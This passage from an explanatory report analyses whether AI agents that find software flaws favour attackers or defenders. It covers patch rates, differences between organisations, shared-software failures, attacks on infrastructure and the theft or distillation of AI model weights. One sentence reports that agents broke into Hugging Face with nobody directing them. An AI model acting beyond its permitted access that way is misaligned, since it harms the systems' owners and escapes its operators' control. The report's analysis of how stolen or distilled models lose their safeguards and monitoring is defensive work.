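The model helps explain an older disagreement. Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that searching for flaws does defenders little good, because an attacker is unlikely to find the same ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe agree that this holds when both sides find few flaws, but in their model it stops being true once defenders can find most flaws.

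### Finding flaws without fixing them

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model treats a flaw as harmless once the defender finds it. This simplification was reasonable when finding flaws was the slow part, but it no longer is. The table uses a modified model in which the defender fixes only some of the flaws it finds before the attacker can use them.

| Flaws each side finds, of 100 | Attacker's usable flaws if defender fixes all it finds | If defender fixes 90% | If defender fixes 12% |
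|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 50 | 25 | 28 | 47 |
| 90 | 9 | 17 | 80 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 | 88 |

The last column uses the share of open-source flaws reported by Anthropic that maintainers had fixed by early November. That share should rise, but a flaw counts as fixed once the maintainer produces a fix, even if users have not installed it.

In this version of the model, the attacker's total peaks when each side has found 50 ÷ f flaws, where f is the share that the defender fixes. If f is below one half, reaching the peak would take more than the 100 flaws in the program, so better searching by both sides always helps the attacker. Defenders therefore benefit from better searching only if they fix more than half of what they find before attackers can use it.

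Garfinkel and Dafoe also assume that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If both use similar models, they will probably find many of the same flaws, which helps the defender. In the case where each side finds 50 flaws, complete overlap would leave the attacker with none instead of 25. Aisle's success with smaller models is weak evidence that different models find the same flaws. However, overlap helps only a defender who searches in time and with a model at least as good as the attacker's.

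The assumption that twice the effort finds twice as many flaws until none are left is also unrealistic, because searches turn up flaws that somebody has already found. If each search of the program found one of its 100 flaws at random, a defender would need about 230 searches to find 90 of them and about 460 to find 99. Garfinkel and Dafoe find that these diminishing returns do not change the basic pattern, but they mean that reaching the later stage takes more effort.

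The number of flaws left is also an incomplete measure of safety, because some attacks need more flaws than others. Going from 25 usable flaws to nine may do little to stop an attacker who needs only one, but it could make a much larger difference if the attack requires a chain of three different flaws, as some browser attacks do.

### Does new code replace the old flaws?

The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe say that defenders have the advantage in the long run if they can find most of the flaws in their systems, and find them faster than new ones appear.

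Suppose programmers add 10 flaws to a product each month, and defenders find and fix 10% of its remaining flaws each month. The number of flaws will settle at 100, because defenders then fix 10 a month, as many as programmers add. If defenders use agents to double their rate to 20%, the number settles at 50. But if programmers also use agents to write twice as much code with the same density of flaws, the number returns to 100.

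According to Security Weekly's *It's More Secure When It's Disabled*, Microsoft's September 2026 release fixed roughly 972 vulnerabilities, a record, and 112 of them were critical. We can't tell from a count of fixes whether Microsoft is working through a large stock of old flaws or adding new ones quickly. If the number of flaws found fell over a long period while the searches stayed at least as good, that would be evidence that the stock was running down.

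Individual products provide some encouraging evidence for defenders. Mythos Preview found little left to fix in curl, and Android's Rust code has hardly any memory flaws. If new C++ code had memory flaws at the same rate as Android's older C and C++ code, a company would add about a thousand with every million lines, however good its search tools were. The choice of programming language may therefore matter more to the long-run balance between attackers and defenders than the speed of searching for flaws.

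Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* considers a future in which people have AI write programs whenever they need them. In the optimistic version, agents continuously scan and repair all this software. But vendors usually control when today's commercial products get patched, so customers' agents could find flaws that they have no right or ability to fix. Schneier expects attackers to concentrate on old software where defenders can find flaws but cannot reliably patch them.

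### Why the answer differs between organisations

Schneier and Raghavan sort systems by how easily their owners can confirm a flaw and fix it. They most expect defence to win in phones, browsers and major internet services, which are easy to patch. They expect industrial equipment and connected appliances to remain exposed, because their owners rarely update them and sometimes can't. Large distributed systems fall in between. An agent may find a possible flaw in the code, but engineers struggle to reproduce it among thousands of interacting services.

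| Organisation | Who can fix its systems | Main benefit from agents | Main remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large cloud provider | Mostly its own engineers | Finding and fixing flaws in its own code | One flaw can affect many customers |
| Small firm | Mostly its suppliers | Automatic fixes in the products it buys | Nobody to check settings or answer alerts |
| Hospital with old equipment | Equipment makers, if they still support it | Finding exposed devices and sorting alerts | Devices that it cannot update or switch off |
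| Industrial plant | Its engineers and suppliers, during shutdowns | Testing updates before a shutdown | Long waits between updates |

A large cloud provider can search its own code for flaws with the best models, fix what it finds and install the fixes itself. It also has people on duty at night. It is the best placed of the four to reach the stage where better searching favours defenders, though attackers gain more from breaking into it than into almost any of its customers.

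The dental wholesaler depends on its suppliers for protection. It could move its customer database to a cloud service and get much of the provider's protection without hiring anyone. It would still have to set up its employees' accounts properly and choose a login method that phishing cannot defeat, because the provider cannot tell a thief with a valid login from an employee.

A hospital may own a scanner that works well but runs software its maker no longer supports. Schneier and Lie suggest that Mythos Preview is worse at finding flaws in such specialised software because little in the model's training data resembles it. This protects the hospital only until an attacker with expertise in medical devices uses the model to do the rest of the work. Makers and outside researchers with that expertise need access to strong models too, and Schneier and Lie complained that Anthropic had given access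 to only about 50 organisations. Anthropic has since widened access, including to healthcare.

If an industrial plant stops for updates every six months, a fix will wait three months on average to be installed. An agent that wrote the fix in an hour instead of a week would barely shorten the delay. The plant therefore has to rely on other protections. Schneier and Raghavan recommend putting equipment that cannot be patched behind a restrictive, constantly updated firewall, so the equipment never communicates freely with the internet.

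In a joint statement, the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States give similar advice (Five Eyes cyber security agencies, 2026). They urge leaders to disconnect systems that do not need outside access and to prioritise updates for operational systems with long update cycles. They call unsupported systems "easy targets". They expect AI to improve defence over time, but say it is already speeding up attacks.

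NCSC predicted in May 2025 that these differences would grow. Its *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* says there will "almost certainly be a digital divide" between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large proportion that are more vulnerable. NCSC saw only a remote chance that everyone would have access to AI for cyber defence by 2027.

That part of the forecast has held up well. Maintainers are overwhelmed, organisations take weeks to install fixes, and developers still limit who can use their best models for security work. NCSC was less accurate about how quickly agents would improve. It thought advanced attacks automated from beginning to end were unlikely by 2027. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face with nobody directing them, although this was an accident.

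Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* summarises a UK survey which found that small and medium-sized firms remained less resilient than large ones. In the same survey, 69% of large businesses reported a breach or attack, compared with 43% of businesses overall. These figures do not show that small firms are safer, because large companies are more attractive targets and have more staff who can notice an attack.

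### The same flaw in widely shared software

Most attacks harm one organisation at a time, but if many organisations depend on the same product, a single flaw could harm all of them at once. Suppose each of 1,000 companies has a 1% chance of a serious outage in any week. If the outages are unrelated, about ten companies will have one each week, and the others can help or take over their work. If all the outages come from one shared product, the average is still ten a week, but all 1,000 companies fail together about once every two years.

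Two past events illustrate the danger, though neither involved agents. In May 2017, self-spreading ransomware called WannaCry exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier. Britain's National Audit Office reported that the attack disrupted about a third of hospital trusts in England and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The crashes stopped flights and disrupted hospitals in several countries.

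Agents make it easier to find a flaw in shared software and build an exploit for it. To cause mass harm, an attacker would also need the flaw to be reachable on a large share of the computers that run the software, and would have to use it before most owners could respond. The damage would then have to last. CrowdStrike reported that 97% of the computers affected by its faulty July 2024 update were back online within a week. An attacker might try to slow recovery, but no published test measures whether agents can make recovery harder on a large scale.

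Automatic updates are the fastest way to repair a shared flaw, but they can also carry a mistake or an attacker's code to every customer. Makers can reduce this risk by releasing an update to a small group first.

### Many attacks at once

The campaign against 1,200 websites is good evidence that agents can attack many targets at once. Meserole argues that small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government will be especially exposed, because skilled attackers did not previously think them worth the effort.

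Many intrusions can occur without causing a catastrophe. In the UK survey that Osborne Clarke describes, attacks affected more than four in ten businesses, but only 5% reported losing revenue or share value as a result. To cause mass harm, many attacks would have to spread beyond the first machine and interrupt something people urgently need. They would also have to happen close enough together to overwhelm the specialists who help victims recover.

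The shortage of specialists is more worrying, because many victims rely on the same ones. If ten towns' water utilities use the same response firm, each may have a sensible plan that works only if the other nine do not need help that week. Agents could do some of the recovery work, but there is little public evidence on how well they do it.

### Damage to power or water

Attackers, many of them working for states, already target essential services. NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that in the year to May 2026 the agency had managed more than 200 incidents affecting Britain's critical infrastructure and its suppliers. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that NCSC believed about three-quarters of these were linked to states. The figures do not show how many incidents interrupted a service.

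In November 2026, NCSC's *Cyber chief* warned of AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years, and blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving old weaknesses in place. The warning forecasts attacks, but not necessarily successful ones. Mythos Preview has completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system, but only in some attempts and with nobody defending the system.

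In December 2015, human attackers broke into Ukraine's power companies and cut off about 225,000 customers, according to the US government's account. Staff restored the supply within hours by operating equipment by hand. To cause mass harm, an attacker would have to get from a company's office computers to its control equipment, understand that equipment well enough to interrupt the service, and keep it interrupted despite safety systems and staff. Agents have become much better at the first task. The simulated range provides some evidence about the second, and there is very little evidence about the third.

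Independent safety systems and manual controls therefore keep much of their value against agents. They limit the damage even when an intruder has full control of a computer, as long as the intruder cannot also reach them through the network. A utility that removes its manual controls to save money gives up this protection.

### Theft of advanced AI models

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without its developer's safeguards or monitoring. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND defined five security levels for AI developers, each based on the kind of attacker the developer could probably stop.

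| Security level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional looking for easy opportunities | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agency on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
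| 5 | Top state agency on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The levels are useful because "secure" means little without a named attacker, as Saltzer and Schroeder's work factor implied. But RAND measured attackers partly by their staff, time and money, and agents change how much an attacker can do with the same resources. If one person with agents can do the work of ten experts, a developer at level 2 can no longer count on stopping a lone professional. Agents do not provide some of the advantages that RAND's stronger attackers have, such as a bribed employee or a state's ability to tamper with equipment.

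Just Security uses a similar scale for its most worrying kind of agent, which could do the work of tens of experienced hackers over several months with a budget of at least $1 million. Such an agent would match or exceed the level 3 attacker. The article suggests these agents could be feasible before the end of the decade.

None of the real attacks described above involved stealing a leading developer's weights. There is more evidence of distillation, another way to copy a model's abilities, in which a developer trains one model on a stronger model's answers. In September 2026, the NSA (2026), the FBI and CISA warned that AI companies based in China were doing this to American models on an industrial scale. Meserole explains that distillation can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards. RAND's levels do not cover this risk, because the original weights never leave the developer's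 computers. Developers have to detect distillation from how customers use their models.

Someone who stole an AI model would mainly gain time. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones, so a stolen copy of a newly released model would put the thief several months ahead of attackers who waited for a free equivalent. A model stolen before its release could give a longer lead, and defenders would have had no chance to use it first. Theft would not cause mass harm by itself, because the thief would need enough computing power to run the model on a large scale, and its agents would still have to get through each target's protections and responders.
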